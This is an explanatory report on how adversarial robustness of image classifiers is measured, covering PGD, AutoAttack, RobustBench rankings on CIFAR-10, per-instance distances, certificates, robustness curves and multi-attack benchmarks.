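# Evaluating robust models at several levels: single inputs, classes and datasets, with and without attack

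## What do clean accuracy and robust accuracy measure, and what do they leave out?

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which are programs that take an image and return one label from a fixed list. Almost all of them are now neural networks. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier return a wrong label. An adversarial example is an input altered to cause such an error.

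Papers and public rankings usually summarize a robust classifier with two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. Both are averages over a test set, so two models with the same clean and robust accuracy can fail on different images and be robust on different classes.

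The standard test dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 10,000 test images. It is easy by current standards, yet *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the best clean accuracy at about 100% and the best robust accuracy at barely more than 70%.

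### The threat model

A claim of robustness needs a limit on what the attacker may do, because an attacker who may repaint a picture entirely can always turn a horse into a dog. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model, which specifies the attacker, into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong label or one particular wrong label. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters (the "white-box" setting), because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once an attacker learns the secret.

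The rest of this report mostly needs the capabilities, so "threat model" here means the set of changes that an attacker may make to an input. The usual set for CIFAR-10 allows a change of at most 8/255 to every pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so the attacker may shift each one by up to eight steps. In symbols, the allowed perturbations are

$$\Delta=\{\delta:\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\},\qquad \varepsilon=8/255,$$

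where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The images within reach of an original image $x$ form the "ε-ball" around $x$. An instance is one test image $x$ together with its correct label $y$.

### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Adversarial training, the most successful defence so far, builds the attack into the training of the model. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a network $f_\theta$ to lower a loss $L$, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

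$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer changes the parameters to lower the loss under that perturbation. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD).

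1. Start from a random perturbation $\delta^0$ inside the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Wherever the total change now exceeds $\varepsilon$, cut it back to $\varepsilon$. This is the projection.
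5. Repeat from step 2.

One round of steps 2 to 4 is

$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{proj}_\Delta\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y\big)\Big).$$

Bartoldson and colleagues used ten steps with $\alpha=2/255$, so a pixel value can move from the centre of the ball to its edge in four steps. They say a ten-step attack makes a training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. An evaluator can run the same procedure on a finished model, keeping the parameters fixed and usually taking more steps.

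### From definition to measurement

For a test set of $n$ instances, write $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big],$$

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{for every}\ \delta\in\Delta\big].$$

The allowed perturbations include making no change, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The difference between them is the share of fragile instances, which the model classifies correctly only without an attack. The rest are either robustly correct or misclassified even without an attack.

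Robust accuracy is hard to compute because the model must be correct for every allowed perturbation of an input. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) points out that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice rules it out for large models. Evaluators attack the model instead. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, since a better one might succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and adding a new attack to the evaluation can lower it but not raise it.

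Mathematical certificates give a lower bound on true robust accuracy by proving, for particular images, that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. For one CIFAR-10 network trained for such proofs, this bound is close to the upper bound from attacks, with 32.24% of test images covered by proofs and 32.64% still classified correctly under attack. That training also lowers clean accuracy, to 44.73%. For networks without such training, the certified lower bound is often far below accuracy under attack, so rankings of the strongest models use only the upper bound.

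That bound can be very loose. A CIFAR-10 model using the k-Winners-Take-All defence had 52.4% robust accuracy in its developers' evaluation. A stronger set of attacks later reduced the same model's robust accuracy to 18.50%, and repeated runs of two of those attacks reduced it to 7.40%.

### AutoAttack

The stronger set of attacks was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) proposed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* as a minimum test for every new defence. They traced many inflated results to two features of ordinary PGD. One is its fixed step size, which users often choose badly. The other is its usual loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. When that probability is almost exactly 1, the gradient rounds to zero in computer arithmetic and PGD has no direction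 to follow. Multiplying all of a network's raw output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of the network's decisions. On one CIFAR-10 model, 79.67% of images were still correctly classified after an attack on the cross-entropy loss, compared with 40.22% after AutoAttack.

AutoAttack consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far.
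- APGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

For a network with raw scores $z$, the basic form of the second loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

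where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying all scores by the same constant changes numerator and denominator alike, so the trick that defeats cross-entropy has no effect here.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. With $\mathcal A$ for the set of attacks and $a(x_i)$ for the image that attack $a$ produces from $x_i$, the measured value is

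$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{a\in\mathcal A}\ \mathbf 1\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big].$$

Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst case across attacks for each image and then averaging over images, rather than reporting accuracy under the strongest single attack, because different attacks break different images. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, a model by Wang and Zhang had accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% under four separate attacks, but 29.35% under the four combined. The model therefore classified 184 of the 10,000 test images correctly under the strongest single attack but misclassified them under at least one of the others.

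Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of them, and in 13 cases the drop was larger than 10 percentage points. Most published figures of that period were therefore too high, and by amounts that differed from paper to paper, which made comparisons between papers unreliable. Comparing attacks poses a similar problem. Cina, Rony and colleagues, who built AttackBench for this purpose, object that each new attack outperforms its predecessors under its own experimental setup, implementation and computing budget.

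### The RobustBench ranking

RobustBench is a public leaderboard meant to test all models the same way. Croce and colleagues, who founded it, run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves. They exclude three kinds of model that tend to make standard attacks fail without really being more robust: models whose gradients are zero, models with random components, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. They also invite outsiders to try other attacks on the listed models. A separate column, "best known robust accuracy", shows the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained for each model, and the leaderboard ranks models by that figure.

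The top seven places in the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$ on 2 April 2026 were as follows. WideResNet is a common type of image network, and the numbers after the name give its depth and width.

| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
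| 2 | MeanSparse, added to the model in rank 1 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS, a mixture of two networks | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| 7 | MeanSparse, added to the model in rank 4 | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

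MeanSparse, in second place, is an operator inserted into a network after adversarial training to suppress small variations of its internal features around their mean. Under AutoAttack, it appears to raise the leading model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would put it first. The best known estimate of its robust accuracy is 73.10%, which puts it behind the model it was supposed to improve.

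The difference comes from an adaptive attack, one fitted to the particular defence. An operator that flattens small variations also flattens the gradient, so the gradient no longer guides AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. The adaptive attack combined APGD with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which leaves the network unchanged when computing its output but replaces the problematic component with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a component that changes its input only slightly, the approximation can simply pass the input through unchanged. The adaptive attack succeeded on 218 more images, which lowered the AutoAttack figure by 2.18 points.

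The same happened to the MeanSparse model in seventh place, which lost 3.14 points and fell below its base model, in fourth place. It happened again on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, where RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack but at most 42.25% in fact, against 42.66% for its base model. After three reversals, it is hard to conclude that the MeanSparse operator improves robustness. The reversals don't show that it does harm, because all these figures are upper bounds, and the CIFAR-10 leader, which is 61 images ahead of second place, could still lose accuracy under stronger attacks.

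### Accuracy against robustness

Early adversarially trained models had lower clean accuracy than ordinary models, and around 2019 many researchers came to see this trade-off as unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues argued that clean and robust accuracy can conflict in principle. Zhang and colleagues designed a training loss, TRADES, with a weight that sets the balance between performance with and without attack. The older entries on RobustBench fit that view. The ordinary model listed there for reference has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained model of Madry and colleagues, from 2018, has 87.14% and 44.04%, and the TRADES model of 2019 has 84.92% and 53.08%.

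Later models improved both clean and robust accuracy. The current leader's clean accuracy is 1.1 points below the ordinary model's, compared with 7.6 points for the model of Madry and colleagues. Its developers still trained it with the TRADES loss, but they used a much larger network and 300 million additional synthetic images. The ranking shows that much of the early loss in clean accuracy was avoidable, but not whether clean and robust accuracy still conflict for a fixed model and dataset, because size and data changed along with the method.

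The strongest models still show a tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an accurate one, has 1.51 points more clean accuracy than the leader and 4.00 points less robust accuracy. If a fraction $q$ of inputs comes from attackers and all errors are equally harmful, the leader's errors do less harm in total when $4.00\,q>1.51\,(1-q)$, or when attackers supply more than about 27% of the inputs. Few applications are likely to face that many attacks. Carlini and colleagues note that where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be too much.

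### Limits of the ε-ball

Robust accuracy also depends on the choice of ball. The definition assumes that every image in the ball should still get the original label. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 images that their leading model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one human gave it with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. In 39% of those, the model and most of the humans agreed on the same wrong class because the attack had made the image show a different object. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

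The study was small, and its authors judged the images themselves. They also looked only at images the model had got wrong, so removing some could only raise the score. Still, a few hundred images in which a person cannot find the labelled object make 100% an unreasonable target. That is also several times the number of images that separates the top two models.

Robust accuracy at $\varepsilon=8/255$ also does not show how much more change a correctly classified image could have withstood, or how accurate the model is on rotated images, blurred images or photographs from another dataset. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model of small pixel changes highly limited, but defend it as useful because it is precise and because a model that fails against such changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. A model that withstands small pixel changes may still fail against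 those attacks.

### What averaging hides

Even with a perfect attack and a fair threat model, an average discards information. Let $s_i$ equal 1 if instance $i$ counts as correct, clean or under attack, and 0 otherwise, and let $n_k$ be the number of test images in class $k$. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\Big(\frac1{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}s_i\Big).$$

The bracket on the right is the accuracy on class $k$. Overall accuracy is a weighted mean of class accuracies, each of which is a mean over instances. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so every class has a weight of one tenth. If robust accuracy on cats falls by 20 points, overall robust accuracy falls by 2 points, and a 20-point gain on ships cancels that overall fall.

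Take an invented test set of five cats and five ships. R stands for robustly correct, F for fragile and W for wrong.

| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Cat 5 | Ship 1 | Ship 2 | Ship 3 | Ship 4 | Ship 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | R | R | R | F | W | R | R | R | F | W |
| Model B | W | F | F | W | R | R | R | R | R | R |

Both models have six images in state R, two in F and two in W, which gives each a clean accuracy of 80% and a robust accuracy of 60%. Model A has 60% robust accuracy on both classes, while model B has 100% on ships and 20% on cats. Per-class accuracies would show this difference, but not which images each model gets wrong. If model A's results on cat 1 and cat 5 were swapped, every overall and per-class average would stay the same, although the model would fail to recognise a different cat.

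A real test set leaves much more room for such differences. The models in first and third place on the leaderboard fail under AutoAttack on 2,629 and 2,841 of the 10,000 images. With the same leaderboard entries, the two models could differ on as few as 212 images or as many as 5,470, more than half of the test set. They differ on 212 if the third-place model fails on every image that the first-place model fails on, and on 5,470 if they have no failures in common.

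## How is robustness measured for a single input?

To find out how many images two models really differ on, an evaluator needs each model's result on each image. The simplest record puts every instance into one of the three states from the cat and ship example: robustly correct, fragile (correct only without an attack) or wrong. With $n_R$, $n_F$ and $n_W$ for the numbers of instances in these states among $n$,

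$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{n_R+n_F}{n},\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=\frac{n_R}{n}.$$

For the model at the top of the RobustBench ranking, the published averages amount to 7,371 robustly correct, 1,997 fragile and 632 wrong images.

Running the model once on the clean image shows whether an instance is wrong. Distinguishing robustly correct instances from fragile ones is less certain, because the result depends on the attacks used. In practice, "robustly correct" means that every attack so far has failed. For each fragile instance, an attack has produced an altered image that the model misclassifies, which anyone can check.

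### Stable predictions can be wrong

A prediction is stable if no allowed perturbation changes it, that is, if $f(x+\delta)=f(x)$ for every $\delta\in\Delta$. Stability does not depend on the correct label $y$. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes robustly correct instances as those that are both correct and stable, and calls the share of stable instances in a test set "perturbation stability". A program that labels every image "cat" has a perturbation stability of 100%, but its clean and robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 are both 10%.

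Perturbation stability counts the robustly correct instances plus the misclassified instances whose predicted label never changes under perturbation. It therefore lies between robust accuracy and robust accuracy plus the clean error rate. For the RobustBench leader, the range is 73.71% to 80.03%. Narrowing it would take a separate attack on the 632 misclassified images that tries to change each predicted label to any other label, because an ordinary attack only tries to cause a misclassification.

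Checking whether a model's prediction changes when an image is perturbed doesn't require a correct label. Without one, however, the check can't distinguish a robustly correct prediction from a stable error.

Wu and colleagues introduced the measure to study the width of networks. They trained 34-layer WideResNets of several widths on CIFAR-10 using the TRADES loss, with the same weight on its robustness term, and compared the networks at the point in training where each had its highest robust accuracy. Stability fell steadily as width grew, although wider networks had better clean accuracy. The network with ten times the base width had slightly lower robust accuracy than the one with five times. Stability also fell during training, which makes sense if an untrained network gives nearly everything the same label.

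Wu and colleagues argue from this that the underlying trade-off is between clean accuracy and stability, and that robust accuracy follows from it. Part of that claim is true by definition, because robust accuracy counts the instances that are both correct and stable. Their finding that stability falls as networks get wider is empirical, but it holds for a fixed weight on the robustness term. They also found that wide networks do better with a larger weight, so the result is a reason to tune the weight rather than to avoid wide networks.

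### Minimal adversarial distance

The three states treat all fragile instances alike. At $\varepsilon=8/255$, an image that the model misclassifies after a change of 0.5/255 counts the same as one that withstands every change up to 7.9/255. The minimal adversarial distance tells them apart. It is the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the input:

$$d^*(x)=\min\big\{\|\delta\|_p:\ f(x+\delta)\ne y,\ \ x+\delta\ \text{a valid image}\big\}.$$

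A wrong instance has $d^*=0$, a fragile one has $0<d^*\le\varepsilon$, and a robustly correct one has $d^*>\varepsilon$. The distance $d^*$ therefore determines an instance's state for every $\varepsilon$.

The subscript $p$ indicates how size is measured. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of absolute changes, and the $\ell_0$ "norm" is the number of values changed.

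For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance has a simple formula. Suppose the label depends on the sign of $g(x)=w\cdot x+b$. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the distance from a correctly classified $x$ to the decision boundary, where $g=0$, is

$$d^*(x)=\frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Take an input with two pixel values and two models that both give it a score of 1. Model A has weights $(5,0)$ and model B has weights $(3,3)$. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the distance to the decision boundary is $1/5=0.20$ for A and $1/\sqrt{18}\approx0.24$ for B. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it is $0.20$ for A and $1/6\approx0.17$ for B. On this input, model B is therefore more robust to $\ell_2$ changes, and model A is more robust to $\ell_\infty$ changes. All four distances are exact, and the rankings differ because the two norms measure the size of a change differently.

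A neural network has curved boundaries and no such formula, so evaluators search for small adversarial perturbations instead. They commonly use three attacks.

- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, replaces the network around the current image with a linear approximation, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats this until the label changes. It is fast, but the boundary it crosses need not be the nearest one.
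- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes $\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max(z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i,\,0)$, where $z$ are the network's raw scores for the perturbed image. The second term is positive as long as the correct label has the highest score. A large $c$ puts the emphasis on misclassification and a small $c$ on keeping the change small, so the attack tries many values of $c$ and keeps the smallest successful perturbation.
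- FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, also moves towards a linear approximation of the boundary, but biases each step towards the original image. After a success, it moves part of the way back to the original and continues the search from there.

All of these methods can overestimate $d^*$. A misclassified image at distance $\hat d$ proves that $d^*\le\hat d$, but a closer one may exist. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance for each image can reduce this error.

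In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) show that the size of the error depends on the norm. They assembled sets of minimum-distance attacks and ran them on 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. They used 1,000 images per model and up to 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. On 13 models not used to choose the attacks, robust accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ changes was on average 0.2 points higher than with AutoAttack, so AutoAttack was slightly stronger. Under $\ell_2$ changes, robust accuracy was on average 1.5 points lower than with AutoAttack. For one ImageNet model, the new attacks reduced it from 20.3% to 15.5%.

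Even the combined minimum depends on which attacks are in the collection. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) explains that AttackBench scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks together. A perfect score means only that no other attack in the collection did better. If all of them miss the same adversarial example, an attack can score perfectly even though the distance it found is too high. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, and they warn that their method does not faithfully evaluate models that hide or distort gradients.

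### Counting the steps of an attack

Counting how many PGD steps it takes until the model misclassifies an input gives an estimate that takes less compute. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) uses this count during training to give more weight to images near a decision boundary. Training requires estimating every image's robustness repeatedly, so speed matters more than precision. The procedure starts from the unmodified image with the counter at zero. Before each step, it adds 1 if the model still classifies the current image correctly, and it stops after a fixed number of steps $K$, often ten.

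The count says little about distance. Each step changes a pixel value by at most $\alpha$, so a misclassification after $k$ steps proves only that

$$d^*(x)\le\min(k\alpha,\varepsilon).$$

With $\alpha=2/255$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$, if the attack succeeds after one step, the distance is at most 2/255, but from the fourth step on the bound stays at 8/255. The maximum count is also ambiguous. Because the procedure checks the image before each step, an image that breaks only at the tenth step gets the same count of ten as an image that never breaks.

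The count also depends on the path the attack takes. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a CIFAR-10 image that looked robust because it received the maximum count of 50. PGD had got stuck after about 14 steps, and the loss no longer rose. A version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size broke the same image at the fifteenth step. The count therefore errs on the high side, like the distance, when used to test whether an input is robust. It can err in either direction when used to rank inputs by vulnerability, because an image very close to the boundary may need several steps if the gradient first points the wrong way.

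These errors had consequences for training. The model trained with weights from step counts did better than ordinary adversarial training against a PGD attack with 100 steps, but was well below it against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the step count with a probabilistic margin,

$$\mathrm{PM}(x)=p_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}p_j(x),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$. The margin is positive for a correct prediction, negative for a wrong one and zero on the boundary. It varies continuously and, on the clean image, requires no attack at all.

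The margin depends on the scale of the raw scores, however, so it does not measure distance to the decision boundary. If a two-class network gives raw scores of 2 and 1, the margin is about 0.46. Multiplying all scores by ten raises it to 0.9999 without changing any decision or moving the boundary. The margin can still help to find vulnerable training images within one model, which is how Wang and colleagues intended to use it. When two models are compared, a larger margin may only reflect greater confidence.

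### Certificates and conflicting measurements

A certificate errs on the low side. The certified radius $r(x)$ is a distance within which a mathematical proof rules out any change of prediction. For a correctly classified input,

$$r(x)\le d^*(x)\le\hat d(x).$$

The instance is robustly correct if $\varepsilon$ is below $r$ and fragile if $\varepsilon$ is at least $\hat d$. Between the two values, we can't tell which it is. This is the case for only 40 of 10,000 images with the certified CIFAR-10 network in the previous section, but it may be the case for most of the test set with a network that wasn't trained for proofs.

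The proof behind a certified radius shows only that the prediction stays the same within that radius, so a wrong prediction can also have a large certified radius. An evaluator has to check the prediction against the true label before counting the input as robust.

Suppose that for one correctly classified image the certified radius is 1/255, FAB finds an adversarial example at 5/255, and PGD fails in all of its ten steps at $\varepsilon=8/255$. The image is fragile at 8/255, because FAB's example is enough to show this no matter how many other attacks fail. If FAB had returned 9/255 and PGD had succeeded within 8/255, PGD's example would show the same thing. The low certified radius is consistent with both results, since it may be a loose lower bound.

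If an adversarial example lies inside the certified radius, there must be a mistake somewhere. The software may have a bug, or the certified radius and the distance to the adversarial example may refer to different norms or different classifiers. Randomized smoothing, for example, certifies the majority vote of a network over many noisy copies of an image, but not the network's prediction on a single copy.

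### Robustness curves

Once every test image has a distance, the evaluator no longer has to choose one $\varepsilon$. A robustness curve, which Göpfert and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019), plots the share of broken inputs against the size of the perturbation:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1\big[d^*(x_i)\le\varepsilon\big].$$

At $\varepsilon=0$, the curve gives the clean error rate. At any other $\varepsilon$, the robust accuracy is $1-R(\varepsilon)$. Attacks can overestimate distances but not underestimate them, so a measured curve lies on or below the true one and can miss some broken inputs.

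Two curves can cross. Here are invented distances for two models on four images, in units of 1/255.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Broken at 4/255 | Broken at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 3 | 12 | 14 | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 0% | 75% |

Model A ranks first at 8/255, but model B ranks first at 4/255. Model B withstands small changes to all four images. Model A fails under small changes to two of them but withstands changes well beyond the usual limit on the other two.

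Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found such reversals between published CIFAR-10 models. Their results include models trained with standard adversarial training, KW (which uses a loss that allows for the worst perturbation) and two versions of maximum margin regularization (MMR), which pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. The figures are the shares of test images broken by $\ell_\infty$ changes.

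| $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | KW | MMR with adversarial training | MMR for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four robust methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255, though only by one point. These were small networks with two convolutional layers, far weaker than current ones, and the developers had trained at least one of them for changes of only 2/255. The figures are therefore weak evidence about which method is best today. However, the methods rank in a different order at each of these values of $\varepsilon$, all of which are common in the literature.

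Testing a few more perturbation sizes does not solve the problem in general. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two disjoint sets of perturbation sizes, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every size in the first set and the other is better at every size in the second. They also reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them reported results for only one size.

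A curve can also show that training fit one value of $\varepsilon$ too closely. On two simple image datasets, Risse and colleagues saw the slope of the curve change at about the $\varepsilon$ used in training. This would happen if training had moved the boundaries only just beyond the limit of the test, but a change in slope alone does not prove it.

Among stronger models, Scionis and colleagues found fewer reversals in ranking. Under $\ell_\infty$ changes, they observed only one pair of models, on ImageNet, whose curves cross beyond the standard $\varepsilon$. Under $\ell_2$ changes on CIFAR-10, a model trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes has 70.3% robust accuracy at the standard size of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for a model by Maini and colleagues trained against $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes together, but the second model is more robust at larger sizes.

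When Scionis and colleagues recomputed the $\ell_2$ ranking of the 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten perturbation sizes, 17 of the models moved by at least five places. Some movement is inevitable, because near $\varepsilon=0$ the models are ranked by clean accuracy.

They propose to rank models by the area under the curve of robust accuracy. Each image contributes to the area from zero up to its own distance, so the area equals the average distance over the test set. The Defense Optimality Index of Scionis and colleagues divides this average by that of an imaginary model whose distance on each image is the largest of any model in the comparison. In the invented example, the averages are 7.75 for model A, 7.25 for model B and 9.75 for the imaginary model, which gives indices of 79% and 74%.

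The index removes the need to choose an $\varepsilon$, but it ranks model A first although that model loses half of the images to a change of 4/255. A few very large distances can make up for many small ones. The index also places Maini and colleagues' model slightly ahead of the $\ell_\infty$-trained model under $\ell_2$ changes, at 60.4 against 59.5, despite the gap of more than 11 points at the standard size. The area gives equal weight to every size of change, but the more useful ranking depends on how large a change an attacker can make in the application. Scionis and colleagues themselves advise looking at where along the curve robustness matters most.

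### Accuracy against several attacks

An attacker may also have several kinds of change to choose from. Suppose a model has 60% robust accuracy against each of two attacks. Its accuracy against an attacker who can use either one may be anything from 20% to 60%. With ten images, each attack breaks four. If both break the same four, six images survive. If one breaks images 1 to 4 and the other breaks images 5 to 8, only two survive. In general, for accuracies $a$ and $b$,

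$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\ \le\ \text{accuracy against both}\ \le\ \min(a,b).$$

Knowing the clean accuracy $c$ narrows the range, because images that the model gets wrong without any attack count as failures under both attacks. The lower limit becomes $a+b-c$ if that is positive. With 80% clean accuracy, the model in the example has between 40% and 60% accuracy against both attacks. Finding the exact figure, which evaluators call the union accuracy, requires the results for each image. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks.

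The upper limit alone can be informative. Scionis and colleagues measured the following robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, at sizes of 12 for $\ell_1$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$. The last column is the lowest of the three.

| Model, and the changes in its training | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | Highest possible union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, $\ell_\infty$ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% | 7.8% |
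| Rade and colleague, $\ell_2$ | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 43.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues, $\ell_1$ | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Maini and colleagues, all three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 36.0% |

Gowal and colleagues' model has the highest Defense Optimality Index of the 20 for $\ell_\infty$ changes, but an attacker who can also use $\ell_1$ changes defeats it on more than 90% of images. The averages do not determine how the other three models rank. Rade's model has the highest ceiling, but Maini and colleagues' model could have the highest union accuracy if the same images fail under all three norms.

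Certificates give a lower bound on union accuracy. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) uses union certified accuracy, which counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly and provably keeps that prediction throughout the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls around it. True union accuracy lies between this figure and the union accuracy under attack.

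### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) was the largest comparison across kinds of attack when it was published. It tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. Besides $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes, the attacks include small shifts of colour, two kinds of spatial distortion, two attacks on the image in its compressed JPEG form, and one limited by a measure of perceptual similarity. No model was trained against all of these attacks.

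Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so an average of raw accuracies would depend heavily on which ones the benchmark includes. Dai and colleagues therefore divide the accuracy of each model $h$ under an attack $P$ by that of a reference network, a ResNet-18 trained against exactly that attack:

$$\mathrm{CR}(h,P)=100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

The competitiveness ratio is 100 when the model does as well as the specialist. The leaderboard ranks models separately by their average ratio over all attacks and by their lowest ratio for any attack. The highest average was 67.76, and the highest worst-case ratio was 3.30.

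Both figures are ratios rather than accuracies, but the worst case implies an upper bound on accuracy. The reference accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a ratio of 3.30 means that the model classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack. Random guessing among ten classes gets 10%, so every model on the leaderboard did worse than guessing under at least one of the 180 attacks. Some of those attacks are much stronger than the usual ones, with $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.1 (about 25/255) and $\ell_2$ changes of up to 2.5. Dividing by the specialist's accuracy partly makes up for this, since a ratio is low only where a network trained for the attack does far better.

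Different models rank first on average and worst-case robustness. The model with the best average was trained against three norms with additional data and has 88.87% clean accuracy. The model with the best worst-case result was trained on perceptual changes and has 72.47% clean accuracy. In further experiments with perceptual training, longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case result, and Dai and colleagues traced the drop to one attack type, elastic distortion. Adding a million synthetic training images also raised the average but left the worst-case result about the same. The two spatial attacks were generally the hardest to withstand, and no model had an average ratio above 38.48 for elastic distortion.

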